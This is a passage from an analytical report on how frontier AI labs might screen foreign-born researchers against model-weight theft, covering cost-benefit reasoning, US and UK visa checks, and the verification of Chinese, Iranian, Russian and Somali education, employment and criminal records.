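The result applies to repeated random checks, such as audits of who has downloaded which files. A lab that runs one background check on each new employee keeps a record of whom it has checked, so it would do best to start with the people most likely to be spies and work down the list. But if it plans to check everyone anyway, the order matters little.

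### When the damage could be enormous

Following up flags may still be worthwhile even though most are false. A stolen frontier model could be worth billions of dollars to a competitor, and a hostile government might use it for cyberattacks or weapons research. If following up a flag takes a few hours, a lab could reasonably follow up 62 false ones to find one thief. The National Research Council accepted this reasoning in principle: setting a check to flag more people makes more sense the more harm a spy could do. It also noted that wrongly rejecting a nuclear physicist does far more harm than wrongly rejecting an airport baggage screener, because the physicist is so hard to replace. Leading AI researchers are also hard to replace.

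A simple formula puts the two sides together:

expected loss = probability × access × damage

Probability is the chance that the person is a malicious insider. Access is the chance that such an insider, in that job, could carry out the theft. Damage is the loss the theft would cause. A precaution is worth taking if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs, and the best precaution is the one whose reduction exceeds its cost by the most.

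The probabilities in the imaginary lab are one in 500 for country X and one in 1,500 for everyone else. In this example, a closer look at someone costs $20,000 and halves the expected loss. Excluding someone removes the whole loss but costs $1 million, the extra value that person would have brought over the next-best candidate. These figures are invented too.

| Damage | Access | Expected loss per person from X | Expected loss per other person | Best choice |
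|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% | $20,000 | $7,000 | Neither precaution |
| $1 billion | 10% | $200,000 | $67,000 | Closer look at everyone |
| $20 billion | 10% | $4 million | $1.3 million | Exclude X, closer look at the rest |
| $40 billion | 10% | $8 million | $2.7 million | Exclude everyone |
| $40 billion | 0.5% | $400,000 | $133,000 | Closer look at everyone |

If a theft would cause $1 billion in damage, many false alarms are justified, but for all staff and not just for people from X. Excluding people from X becomes the best choice once the damage passes about $10 billion, so someone who believes a theft would be catastrophic can make a coherent case for it. But that case is fragile, because the threshold would rise to about $100 billion if insiders were ten times rarer than assumed. The calculation also assumes that a foreign government unable to recruit from one group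 would not recruit from another, whereas Nowrasteh expects that China would respond to a ban on Chinese immigration by recruiting more Americans and others.

His own cost-benefit test depends just as heavily on the damage figure. He estimated that ending Chinese immigration and travel to the United States, and cancelling existing student and work visas, would cost the country $48.8 billion in the first year. Valuing each economic spy at $250 million, the largest court award for stolen trade secrets, he found that the ban would have to stop 195 spies a year to break even. The authorities identified seven in 2019. If each theft cost $10 billion, stopping five a year would be enough, but it is doubtful that every economic spy could steal a frontier model.

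Because so much rests on guesses, the National Research Council advised against using calculations like these to settle policy on polygraph screening. They are more useful for showing which assumptions matter. Above about $30 billion, the formula's best choice is to exclude everyone, including people with no foreign background, which is unworkable because a lab needs staff. The last row of the table shows that if limits on access cut a lone insider's chance of carrying out the theft from 10% to 0.5%, exclusion is no longer the best choice for either group, even at $40 billion. Those limits also protect the lab from insiders the check missed and from employees who become spies three years after being hired.

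## What visa screening checks and what it leaves to the employer

A lab that recruits abroad benefits from one government check, because a foreign researcher needs a visa before she can work in the United States. The officials who screen her can consult intelligence and police files that the lab cannot see. They use those files to decide whether she may enter the country, not whether she should have access to model weights.

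### From the petition to the visa

Suppose the lab wants the researcher with five years in Beijing to come to California. She would probably come on an H-1B, the main temporary visa for skilled workers, or an O-1A, for people of extraordinary ability in fields such as science. The lab first files Form I-129 with US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides whether the job and the worker qualify.

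Part 6 of the form covers export law, under which showing controlled technology to her may require a licence. BIS and DDTC's *Revised Form I-129 Form Requires Petitioners Certify Compliance with Export Controls* (2011), a fact sheet from the two offices that license exports, explains that the employer must certify either that it needs no licence to release its technology to her or that it will withhold the technology until it has one. Employers should make reasonable efforts to review the export regulations before they certify, according to the law firm Masuda Funai's *New Certification Requirement on Form I-129*. The lab gives the government an assurance about its own technology, and USCIS does not send back a report on her past.

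She then applies at a US consulate, where an officer interviews her and decides. The officer must refuse anyone they know, or have reasonable ground to believe, is coming to break US export laws, even if that is only an incidental purpose of the trip. Few consular officers could judge this from a conversation about machine learning, and the State Department has not expected them to. A State Department cable (2002) told officers to learn the Technology Alert List, a catalogue of sensitive fields, and to listen for key words from it in applicants' answers. It covered business activities as well as academic research. The department's separate *Technology Alert List* guidance told officers to refer suspicious cases even when the applicant's field was not on the list.

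An officer with such a suspicion asks Washington for a security advisory opinion. Officials call the request Visas Mantis when the concern is technology. Visas Donkey covers possible watch-list matches, and Visas Condor covers applicants from certain countries, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating Visa Administrative Processing*. The State Department's *9 FAM 40.31 Notes* (2012), part of the manual for consular officers, required officers to request an opinion whenever an applicant might be inadmissible on the technology ground, partly so that other agencies could contribute. Those agencies may include the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and the CIA, according to Washington University in St. Louis.

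The State Department's *9 FAM 40.31 Exhibit I* set four aims for the Mantis visa screening programme. Three concern weapons of mass destruction, destabilizing conventional weapons, and sales to terrorists and their state sponsors. The fourth is to keep American advantages in "certain militarily critical technologies". Frontier AI may well be one of these technologies, but the programme was not designed to protect a company from a commercial rival.

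These details come from old documents. Mantis dates from 1998, and the current chapter of the manual is almost entirely unpublished, as NPZ Law Group's *VISAS MANTIS and Implications for Trump's "Extreme Vetting"* points out. Outsiders therefore don't know which AI specialities now trigger a check, or how much suspicion leads to a refusal. Universities see only which kinds of cases tend to be referred. UCSF's *Administrative Processing for Visa Applications* describes referrals as most common when research may have military uses or when an applicant may have ties to hostile governments.

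An undated post, Chodorow Law Offices' *Advice for Dealing with Long SAO Waits*, put the wait for a security advisory opinion (SAO) at 12 to 14 weeks. An applicant who travels again while the opinion is still valid may face only a lighter check.

The applicant learns very little. According to CU Boulder's *Administrative Processing*, she receives a written notice that her case needs "administrative processing", and the State Department's website may show her application as "refused" even though she can still get the visa. An older part of the State Department's manual, *9 FAM 41.121 Procedural Notes*, required officers to explain the factual basis for a refusal unless the information was classified, sensitive or from another agency. Officers also had to tell applicants when they sent a case to Washington for an advisory opinion, unless it was a security advisory opinion.

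The lab usually learns about the visa screening from the researcher herself. It should not infer much from a long wait, because her field alone could have caused it. A visa also doesn't show that anyone confirmed her account of her time in Beijing, since the agencies may only have searched their files and found nothing.

### A test of where someone has been

Proclamation 10043, which President Trump issued on 29 May 2020, relies less on suspicion of the individual. It bars Chinese nationals from F (student) and J (exchange visitor) visas if they have a link to an entity that "implements or supports" China's military-civil fusion strategy, a policy of making civilian science and industry serve the armed forces. Undergraduates are exempt, but other applicants can be barred even if they have done nothing wrong. Chodorow Law Offices' *Department of Defense Blacklist Will Lead to F and J Visa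 Denials* (2026) lists the links that count: funding from such an entity, a present or past job there, study there, or research there or on its behalf.

The White House argued in 2020 that China was using graduate students to steal American technology and intellectual property. It also said that Chinese researchers abroad were "at high risk of being exploited or co-opted" (quoted by Chodorow Law Offices). On that view, a student with good intentions could still be a risk, because the institution that trained her may later ask her for something.

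The government decides which institutions count under the proclamation but has not published a list of them. The State Department named AI as one of the fields of concern. It also helped pay for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's public tracker of Chinese universities with defence links, but the American Institute of Physics said it was unclear how closely visa decisions would follow the tracker. Border officers apply the proclamation too. Boston University's *Presidential Proclamation Bans Entry to the US* described officers turning students back and revoking their valid visas. The students thought the officers had relied on the names of Chinese undergraduate institutions on the students' CVs or in files on their devices.

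In June 2026 the Defense Department published an updated list of 188 "Chinese military companies" with which it will not do business. Chodorow Law Offices warns that ties to a listed company may lead to an F or J visa refusal, so the list is a partial guide to which companies may raise concerns in visa screening. It includes Alibaba and Baidu, which the department describes as affiliated with China's industry ministry. Some listed companies have few or no military contracts, and Alibaba has sued over its inclusion.

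If the researcher spent her five years at Baidu, a consulate might well refuse her a J visa to visit an American university. But the proclamation would not bar her from getting an H-1B to do the same research at a private lab, where the secrets are probably more valuable. The proclamation affects labs mainly by reducing the number of Chinese graduate students they can later hire.

The State Department revoked more than 1,000 visas in the policy's first few months, according to Reuters' *US has canceled more than 1,000 visas for Chinese nationals* (2020). Consular officers refused another 1,964 in 2021, according to Forbes figures repeated by The PIE News, an international-education publication. CSET's *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students* modelled how the policy's effect would change with the definition of military-civil fusion. It estimated that the policy could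 block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, about a fifth of new Chinese enrolments in American graduate science and engineering, according to Zhu (2021) in *Students hit out at US visa refusals*. The 2021 refusals may be lower than that estimate because consulates resumed student visas only in May, and because people who expect a refusal may not apply.

Zhu's article, *Students hit out at US visa refusals*, appeared in China Daily, a state newspaper with a clear interest in making the policy look absurd, but its examples fit the wording of the rule. A man who wanted to accompany his wife on a visa that does not permit full-time work or study said the officer printed the refusal as soon as he named his university. Another applicant said he lost a visa because his high school was affiliated with Northwestern Polytechnical University. The American Council on Education, which represents US universities,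 understood that the proclamation affected only a small number of graduate students but wanted more openness about decisions.

The test's one practical strength is that it is usually easier to establish where someone studied than whether an official has approached her. But Harbin Institute of Technology and Beihang University, whose graduates reported many of the refusals, are leading science universities with thousands of students. The refusal figures do not show how many of those refused would ever have taken anything.

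### The measures of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with connections to the Communist Party or studying in critical fields. The statement did not define the fields or set a target. In August Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students, so the announcement is a poor guide to how many people lost visas.

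According to Chodorow Law Offices, the State Department revised its manual in June 2025 to tighten the bar on immigrant visas, which lead to permanent residence, for people with ties to a communist party. This less publicized change may matter more to researchers who want to stay. China's Communist Party has about 100 million members, many of whom joined to advance their careers.

Social-media vetting also expanded that June, when the State Department told applicants for student and exchange visas to make their profiles public so that officers could read them. In December it extended the requirement to H-1B workers and their families, so the researcher from Beijing would now go through this vetting. Public posts can reveal a researcher's opinions and sometimes contradict her CV, but they are unlikely to reveal a private arrangement with an official, and a trained agent would avoid posting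 anything suspicious. Some of the new scrutiny was unrelated to theft. A State Department cable that December told officers to look for H-1B applicants who had worked in areas such as content moderation and fact-checking, on the theory that they might have helped to censor Americans.

A September 2025 proclamation, initially in force for 12 months, required employers to pay $100,000 with a new H-1B petition for a worker outside the United States. The payment does not involve a security check. A leading lab can afford it for a researcher it badly wants, but a start-up might look instead for someone already in the country, to whom the payment generally does not apply.

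The country-based entry bans come closer to addressing the problem of unverifiable histories. The first, in June 2025, covered 19 countries and applied only to people who were abroad without a valid visa, according to the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA)'s *DOS Suspension of Visa Issuance to Foreign Nationals from Certain Countries* (2025). A second proclamation took effect on 1 January 2026. Together they restrict nationals of 39 countries and holders of travel documents from the Palestinian Authority, according to AILA's *DOS Delegation of Authority on National Interest Exceptions to Restrictions on Entry* (2026). The government can make exceptions in the national interest, and the second proclamation did not affect existing visas, as the State Department's *Suspension of Visa Issuance to Foreign Nationals* explains.

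The December proclamation (Federal Register, 2025) justifies the bans partly on the grounds that other countries' records are unreliable. According to the proclamation, practically anyone in one unnamed country can buy a civil document, and police records there cannot reliably show whether someone has a criminal history. If officials cannot check people from a country, the proclamation restricts all of them, with some exceptions.

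The December 2025 list included Iran but not China or Russia, the two countries that worry labs most. The bans therefore exclude Iranian researchers whose work abroad an employer could easily check.

### The British scheme

Britain screens for the same risk through the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), which the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office runs. Students and researchers in listed subjects must get a certificate before they start and, on most work and study routes, before they apply for a visa. *Immigration Rules Appendix ATAS* lists artificial intelligence among the research subjects and exempts nationals of 38 countries, including the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the EU member states.

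The application is free and fairly thorough. FCDO's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)* asks for past studies, jobs, publications and funding, an explanation of any gap in employment, and two referees, ideally including one from the applicant's home country. Officials compare the answers with academic and official records. They treat information they cannot confirm as false and refuse the application. At least on paper, this is even harsher than the American clearance rule on doubt, because it treats a failure to verify as a finding against the applicant.

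In 2025 officials approved 28,370 applications under the scheme and refused 1,343, according to the UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026). They refused 346 researchers, about 7%, compared with 4% of students. The government does not break the decisions down by country because it regards the scheme as "country-agnostic", as a minister explained in UK Parliament's *China* (2023). That description is hard to reconcile with the list of exempt nationalities. An American who spent ten years at a company in Shenzhen needs no certificate, and neither does a researcher with Chinese and Canadian citizenship who travels on the Canadian passport.

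The Henry Jackson Society, a think tank that favours a tougher line on China, considers the scheme too lax. It checked researchers in seven sensitive subjects against the Australian tracker and found hundreds at British universities whom America's affiliation test would have kept out of almost all postgraduate study there because of their ties to military-linked Chinese universities. It did not accuse them of wrongdoing, and its comparison does not show whether either country made the right decision about them.

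ATAS hardly covers AI companies. On the work-visa routes, it applies only if the employer also holds a licence to sponsor foreign students. Universities have this licence, but an AI company would not normally need one. The job must also involve PhD-level research and fall under a listed occupation, and the list has no code for software developers. Researchers on a Global Talent visa, which is for leaders in their fields, are exempt even at a university. If the researcher from Beijing took a job at a private lab in London, she would probably never apply for a certificate.

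### Delay, and the case for accepting it

Seema Malhotra, a Foreign Office minister, defended ATAS in a parliamentary debate in January 2026, arguing mainly that nobody can take back sensitive knowledge once it has been shared. According to *Tuesday 13th January 2026* (2026) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings, she said the scheme received about 35,000 applications in the previous year, twice as many as in 2017, and that 98% were processed within the standard 30 working days. Her argument also applies to American screening, and stopping a known agent at a consulate is much easier than catching one inside a lab.

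Officials missed the 30-day standard for the remaining 2%, or 670 of the applications they received between January and mid-November 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2025). In 2022, when the backlog was larger, one applicant had waited 324 days, according to another answer on Parallel Parliament (2022).

Wendy Chamberlain, the MP who had called the debate, described delays of up to six months. At the University of St Andrews, in her constituency, the checks had affected the start dates of a tenth of the students who needed them. A Syrian academic there missed his father's funeral because leaving Britain while his visa renewal was pending would have forced him to restart both his visa and ATAS applications. Chamberlain's staff struggled to find anyone at the Foreign Office who had heard of the scheme, but once the case reached the right team,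 officials finished his check within 14 days.

Chamberlain also passed on reports from the Russell Group, which represents large research universities, that the wait had led researchers to go to other countries and companies to leave joint projects. The reports come from institutions that want faster decisions, and they don't count how many people left. They show that delay deters some researchers, but measuring the loss requires data on where people move. Whether the loss is worth it also depends on how many of the 1,343 refusals prevented harm, which the published figures are not enough to determine.

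### What the lab still has to decide

The US checks depend on how someone arrives. The table compares five routes into a Californian lab for one researcher who spent five years in Beijing.

| How she joins the lab | Consular interview and possible Mantis check | Proclamation 10043 | Employer's export statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Beijing, on an H-1B or O-1A visa | Yes | No | Yes |
| From Beijing, on a J visa as a visiting researcher | Yes | Yes | No |
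| From a US graduate school, switching to H-1B without leaving | Only for her earlier student visa | Only for her earlier student visa | Yes |
| As a permanent resident | No | No | No |
| As a naturalized citizen | No | No | No |

The third route is common among researchers with American PhDs. USCIS runs its own database checks when it changes a researcher's status, but she does not see a consular officer again until she travels and needs a new visa. Her last visa interview may have been six years before she starts at the lab.

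Some screening continues after a visa is issued. The State Department can revoke visas, and in August 2025 it said all of the roughly 55 million visa holders were subject to continuous vetting. This vetting may catch an arrest or a new watch list match, but it would not have detected Linwei Ding copying Google's designs into the Notes app. Applicants for permanent residence and citizenship go through further checks, but visa vetting ends once someone becomes a citizen.

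Visa screening also does not distinguish between jobs within a company. A consular officer does not ask whether a new engineer will tune a customer-service product or handle the weights of an unreleased model, and the engineer could move from one job to the other without another visa interview. Britain's ATAS is stricter, because a researcher needs a new certificate if her employer, job title or project scope changes. British officials also tell the institution whether she passed, although the guidance does not say they will give it the reasons.

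An American lab can confirm that a new employee has permission to work, but it does not receive her visa file. If an officer had doubts about her former company but decided they did not justify a refusal, the lab would not normally find out. It would have to contact the university and the company in Beijing itself.

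## Verifying education, employment and criminal records from China and other closed systems

A lab that writes to a researcher's Chinese university to verify a degree may well get no help. Northwest A&F University's *关于研究生学位认证的操作步骤* (2024), a set of instructions for graduates, says that the university does not verify degrees for companies or individuals and that the only way to verify one is through a government website. China keeps good records of degrees and convictions, and fairly good ones of jobs, but the candidate has to request nearly all of these documents and give them to the foreign employer.

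### Degrees

CHSI is the Chinese Ministry of Education's online database of students and graduates. Under the ministry's rules for the system, *高等学校学生学籍学历电子注册办法*, universities enter the records, provincial authorities supervise them, and CHSI is the only site where anyone can look them up. A separate centre used to verify degrees, but CHSI now takes applications for this too.

Chinese universities issue a graduation certificate, which shows that a student completed the programme, and a degree certificate, which shows that the university awarded the degree. Some people have only one, so a lab should ask for both. As of November 2025, CHSI's online records covered student status and graduation certificates since 2001 and degrees since 1 September 2008, according to South China Normal University's guide for its graduates, *全日制普通本专科毕业生学籍学历学位查询*. Older graduates can apply for a written report.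 According to China Daily's *Brief introduction to verification report* (2018), these reports can cover certificates of any date, as well as transcripts and university entrance exam scores. The 2008 cut-off affects few AI researchers, since someone who graduated at 22 that year is now 40.

The candidate logs in, generates a report with a verification code and sends it to the lab, which enters the code on CHSI. China Daily's *How to verify the online verification report* explains that the code works only while the report is valid, and the candidate may have to extend the report's validity. The lab could instead search by name and certificate number, but would need to authorize the search through the Chinese messaging app WeChat.

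Paper certificates and PDFs are easy to forge, and a careful forger could also copy the CHSI website. The lab should therefore type in CHSI's address rather than follow a link or QR code in the document. This catches most forgeries, but not a genuine degree earned under a stolen name. In 2020 Chen Chunxiu, a woman from Shandong province, looked herself up on CHSI and found she was listed as a graduate of a university she had never attended. Another woman had taken her place there 16 years earlier and earned a real degree, which an employer's check would have confirmed.

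A search can fail for innocent reasons. South China Normal University's note for doctoral applicants, *关于学籍学历信息校验未通过者的说明*, lists changes of name or identity number, mistakes in the university's data and certificates from before 2002. It also mentions serving soldiers and graduates of military academies.

Military academies are the most important gap for a lab. Jishou University's *学籍学历验证或认证办法* explains that people who held military status as students must apply for a written report if the online check fails, submitting copies of their officer's card, enlistment papers, proof of service or discharge, and pages from their personnel file. A candidate might break Chinese secrecy rules by sending such papers to an American company, and one who wanted to hide a military education would leave it off the CV. Civilian universities with defence links, such as Beihang, are in CHSI, so a successful search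 for a Beihang graduate confirms both the degree and a tie that the lab may want to ask about.

### Jobs

CHSI verifies degrees, but China has no equivalent database for employment. The employer holds the contract and the personnel department's records. Many workers also have a personnel file that follows them from school onwards, but a state office or state employer keeps it, and a foreign company cannot request it.

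The simplest employment record is the leaving certificate, which Chinese labour law requires an employer to issue when a contract ends. It shows the dates of the contract, the job and the length of service. Anyone with a printer and a copied company seal can forge one. The employer must keep the old contract for only two years, so it may have no records left to check for someone who left in 2022.

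Social-insurance and tax records are harder to forge. The candidate can download a month-by-month statement of pension and other contributions, usually with a code that others can check on the issuing agency's website. The tax authority's app, which dates from 2019, lists monthly income and the employer that withheld the tax. A screenshot is easy to edit, so the lab should check the code itself or watch the candidate log in and open the record. California employers may not ask about a candidate's pay, so she should hide the amounts before showing the lab the tax record.

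Even a genuine social insurance record can name a company where the person never worked. Many Chinese companies pay contributions through an agency, so the record shows the agency's name instead of the employer's. Some people also pay a company to register them as staff, often to qualify for local benefits. Five years of contributions, with matching tax payments and papers published from the same company, would be hard to fake, but these records would not show what the researcher worked on.

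A candidate can also get a notarial certificate of work experience. The U.S. Department of State's *U.S. Visa* guide to Chinese documents describes it as a brief account of the applicant's work in China. Chinese notaries must verify a claim before certifying it, but for a private-sector job they probably rely on the same leaving certificate and contribution record.

The lab could also ask the candidate's current or former employer, with her written consent. The company has little reason to reply, because it may be a competitor that resents losing her, it has to consider China's data laws, and it loses nothing by ignoring the request. If she still works there, the inquiry could get her fired. A lab should not count a company's failure to reply against her.

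### Convictions

China's Ministry of Public Security's *公安机关办理犯罪记录查询工作规定* (2021) sets out who may request a search of the police's national database of convictions. People may ask about themselves or authorize another adult to ask for them. Employers may ask about staff and intended recruits only where a law or regulation bars offenders from the job, as it does for teachers. They must cite the legal provision and apply to the police where the company is based. An American lab has no local police station in China to apply to, and it could not ask even if it opened a Beijing office, because no Chinese law bars offenders from AI research.

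The candidate can usually get an answer on the spot or within three working days. The police issue a certificate of no criminal record if they find nothing, or a notice refusing the certificate if they find a conviction.

For China's no-criminal-record certificate, only a final court judgment counts as a criminal record, so someone under investigation, or whose case prosecutors dropped, still gets a clean certificate. So does someone who offended before turning 18 and was sentenced to five years or less. The search covers only what officials have entered in the database by the day of the search. The certificate also leaves out administrative penalties, which the police can impose without a trial and which include short periods of detention. Since 1 January 2026, a revised law has sealed records of these penalties, with exceptions for state bodies and for searches that national rules allow.

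Foreigners can get a certificate of no criminal record under the same rules. Beijing Municipal Government's *Regarding Innocent Persons and Those Without a Criminal Record* makes it available to people who have lived in China for at least 180 days, so an American who spent ten years in Shenzhen can get one.

A refusal to certify a clean criminal record can also mislead. Chinese courts have jailed people for criticizing the government online, which a lab in California would be unlikely to hold against an applicant. The lab should ask for the court judgment before drawing any conclusion. The U.S. Department of State's guide describes a notarial certificate for court judgments, so a candidate who still has the original can supply an authenticated copy.

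To use the police document abroad, the candidate takes it to a notary office, which reviews it and issues its own certificate with an English translation. This is the version the U.S. Department of State accepts from immigrant visa applicants. Law and Border's *Getting China Notarial Certificates for Your U.S. Immigration Case* explains that a Chinese notary certifies that the contents are true, whereas an American notary usually only witnesses a signature. But some Chinese certificates confirm only that a document is authentic and a photocopy matches it, so the lab should read the wording.

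Since 7 November 2023, when the Apostille Convention took effect in China, one further certificate, called an apostille, has replaced the chain of stamps from ministries and consulates. China's foreign ministry or an authorized local office issues the apostille, and the lab can check it online. It proves that the notary's signature and seal are genuine but adds no evidence about the candidate's conduct.

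Applicants who are abroad can give relatives in China written permission to apply for the notarial certificate, but some notary offices insist on seeing the applicant, and most will post police certificates only to Chinese addresses. The UK Home Office's *Countries A to F*, a guide to foreign criminal-record checks, tells applicants to apply in person, but its entry on China dates from August 2016, and the 2021 police rules allow applications online or through a representative.

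### What an investigator in China may do

Chinese law has made it dangerous for a lab to pay someone in Beijing to interview a researcher's former colleagues and search court files. The danger is mainly to the people in China who would do the work or answer the questions.

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires a company to have consent or another legal ground before it discloses personal data. Exporting the data can require a government security assessment, a standard contract or an official certification. Rules from March 2024 exempt companies from these export requirements if they export only non-sensitive data on fewer than 100,000 people a year. A short reference for one researcher should qualify, but details of a conviction probably count as sensitive data, which the exemption does not cover. A cautious company would want the researcher's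 written consent in either case. Chinese companies also need official approval before giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement agencies, so a US federal investigator might get even less from a Chinese company than a lab would.

The Counter-Espionage Law is more intimidating because its limits are unclear. Since July 2023 it has covered attempts to obtain documents and data related to "national security and interests", even if they are not state secrets, and it does not define that phrase. It is probably safe to ask a manager when a candidate worked at a company, but asking what the candidate built there may be unsafe if the company develops frontier AI.

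Investigators had reason to be cautious well before then. In 2014 a Shanghai court jailed Peter Humphrey, a British investigator, and his wife and business partner, Yu Yingzeng, for illegally buying personal information, including household registration and travel records. In March 2023 the authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American due-diligence firm, and detained five Chinese employees, later fining the firm about $1.5 million for conducting investigations for foreign clients without approval. In March 2025 Mintz announced that the last of the five had been released. In the spring of 2023 police also questioned staff at the consultancy Bain in Shanghai and raided Capvision, which connects investors with industry experts. There is no public evidence that an ordinary employment check prompted any of these actions, but they gave firms good reason to turn down work on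 sensitive technology.

Searching Chinese records from abroad has also become harder. China's courts began publishing judgments on a national website in 2013. They added about 19 million in 2020 but only about 5 million in 2023. Finding no judgment against a candidate is now very weak evidence that none exists, and a match may be unreliable if thousands of people share her name. Commercial databases of company owners have restricted foreign users, and in April 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, suspended many foreign universities' access to dissertations and some other collections.

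In 2026 a lab can still ask a candidate for her records, check the codes on them on official websites, send her former employer a short request with her written consent, and talk to former colleagues who have left China. It should not pay anyone in China to make discreet inquiries. The hiring country's rules on consent and disclosure also apply.

### Iran, Russia and Somalia

The Iranian page of the U.S. Department of State's *U.S. Visa* guide calls police, court and prison records "available but unreliable". The department does not require them from immigrant visa applicants because its posts cannot verify them. Clean-record certificates issued by Iranian embassies look quite different from those issued in Iran, so an unfamiliar format is not a sign of forgery. The Iran entry in the Home Office's *Countries G to P*, unchanged since October 2015, lists no known way to get a certificate from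 Iran.

Iranian men may also have a card issued after compulsory military service, which shows the dates they served, or an exemption card, which shows why they were exempt. Either can account for a gap of a year or two in a CV, although a lab cannot easily check the card with the Iranian authorities.

Russia's criminal record certificate is more informative than China's. According to the U.S. Department of State, the Interior Ministry must issue one within 30 days to anyone who has lived in Russia, and people abroad can apply through a consulate or a representative. The certificate should list every name the person has used in Russia and every police office that searched its files. Certificates in the format introduced in November 2011 also include expunged convictions, which older certificates omit. A conviction for a serious crime is expunged six years after the sentence ends, so a lab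 should insist on a recent certificate.

The list of names matters because when Russians change their names for reasons other than marriage or divorce, officials issue a new birth certificate and purge the old record. American diplomats in Russia cannot verify civil records either. Russian documents can carry an apostille, but as in China, it authenticates only the signature and seal.

The civil war that followed the collapse of Somalia's government at the end of 1990 destroyed most records. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada quotes US guidance that Somalia had no recognized authority able to issue civil documents. Somalia has since started issuing digital identity cards, but these cannot replace lost police files from the 1980s. However, a Somali researcher who left as a child and studied in Sweden would have excellent records for nearly all of her adult life.

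| Country | What a candidate can produce | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| China | Notarized police certificate with an apostille | Shows only final court convictions |
| Iran | Clean-record certificate from Iran or an embassy | US posts cannot verify it |
| Russia | Interior Ministry certificate, including expunged convictions | US missions cannot verify civil records |
| Somalia | Little or nothing for the years before and during the war | Most old records no longer exist |

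Official guides to these checks can be outdated or rely on untested sources, so they need to be verified too. The Home Office's guide, updated in January 2025, still lists the Afghan embassy in London as the source for Afghan records, although the embassy closed in September 2024. In 2018, CPNI, the British agency that then advised on protecting infrastructure, published a guide to 64 countries. That guide, *Overseas criminal record checks*, acknowledges that the reliability of its sources was not tested.

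Whether a country issues police certificates to job applicants is also a poor guide to the threat it poses, so a missing certificate is not by itself grounds for suspicion. Ireland does not issue them for employment, and Hong Kong generally issues them only for visas and adoptions. India lets a British employer apply directly, with the candidate's consent.

### What a genuine record can prove

Even if every document from Beijing is authentic, the lab can confirm only that the researcher studied where she says she did and that no Chinese court has convicted her. It still doesn't know whether she works for the Chinese state, because the documents come from the same state the lab is worried about. An intelligence service could arrange false papers but would seldom need to, since it is easier to recruit someone with a real degree and career, whose records would all be true. Ji Chaoqun, who gathered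 names for Chinese intelligence while studying in Chicago, was a real engineering student.

Record checks are good at exposing invented histories but nearly useless for detecting a real researcher who has made a secret agreement. By Bayes' rule, a record changes the odds that a candidate is an insider only if insiders and honest candidates differ in how often they can produce it. If 98% of each group can produce a valid degree report and a clean police certificate, the odds do not change. But if one in four impostors and one in 200 honest candidates have a degree that is missing from CHSI and cannot explain why, finding such a gap raises the odds that the candidate is an impostor fiftyfold. These figures are invented for illustration.

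Record checks are still worth doing because they are cheap, catch ordinary CV fraud, and force a hostile state to use people with real careers. Those careers leave traces outside the state's control that a lab can follow.

### Evidence from outside the closed system

Publications are the best of these traces for an AI researcher. A paper shows where its authors worked when they published it, with whom, and often who paid for the research. Conference websites and journals outside China keep copies that a candidate cannot edit. A paper may reveal a post at a defence laboratory that the CV leaves out, or place someone in Beijing during years she claims to have spent in Singapore. But a company may never publish its most valuable research, and author lists sometimes include people who did little work. Many Chinese researchers also have the same name once it is written in the Latin alphabet, so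 the lab should match papers by co-author, subject and email address before it accuses anyone of an omission.

Co-authors can fill some of the gaps. The lab should choose whom to call from the author lists, because a candidate will offer referees who like her. It should prefer people who now live outside China and can talk with less risk. It should ask them factual questions, such as when they worked together, who managed the project, and which part of the code she wrote. Friends can coordinate their answers, but this is difficult to arrange among several people the candidate did not choose. Supervisors at foreign universities are even better sources, because they have often seen the candidate every week for years and have reputations to protect. Neither co-authors nor supervisors are likely to know about a private meeting with an official.

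Identity proofing means establishing that the candidate is the person in the records. The lab should meet her, examine her passport and compare her face with the photograph on the passport's chip. Chinese passports issued since May 2012 contain biometric data. If she also matches old conference videos and a former supervisor recognizes her on a call, a substitution is much less likely. She should list any previous names, since a name change can make a genuine degree look false.

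Years spent in countries with open records are valuable because officials there will often answer an employer. In Canada, for example, a person can submit fingerprints and have the police send the result to a third party with her written consent. If a researcher left China at 22 and has spent twelve years in Toronto and Boston, a lab can check most of her adult history. Checking those years doesn't verify her record in China, but it may make that record less important, since a file from a decade ago would be weak evidence of her present loyalties.

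When an applicant cannot get a police certificate, NHS Employers, which advises Britain's health service on hiring, recommends asking for proof that they tried and then deciding on the wider evidence, including references. A lab could sensibly do the same. It would avoid rejecting candidates because a foreign government refused to issue a certificate, and candidates who had not tried to get one would have to explain why.

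### One candidate's file

Suppose the researcher from Beijing earned a bachelor's degree in Wuhan from 2014 to 2018 and a master's in Toronto from 2018 to 2020, the latter on a Chinese state scholarship. She worked at the Beijing company from September 2020 to August 2025, then spent six months caring for her father. She applied to the lab in March 2026.

In the table, "confirmed" means a source outside her control has established the claim. "Supported" means the evidence fits the claim but leaves a significant gap, and "unverifiable" means the lab has only her word.

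| Claim | Evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| She is the person in her passport | Chip read in person; Toronto supervisor recognizes her on a call | Confirmed |
| Bachelor's degree, Wuhan | Lab enters both CHSI codes | Confirmed |
| Master's degree, Toronto | University registrar replies | Confirmed |
| No convictions in Canada | Police send fingerprint result to the lab | Confirmed |
| Four papers at the company, 2021–2023 | Proceedings; two co-authors now in Zurich and Singapore | Confirmed |
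| Employed there for five years | Contribution and tax records, leaving certificate; company does not reply | Supported |
| No convictions in China | Notarized police certificate with an apostille | Supported |
| Terms of the state scholarship | Her copy of the contract | Supported |
| Unpublished work, 2023–2025 | Her account | Unverifiable |
| No police trouble short of a conviction | Her account | Unverifiable |
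| Six months caring for her father | Her account | Unverifiable |
| No secret agreement with an official | Her account | Unverifiable |

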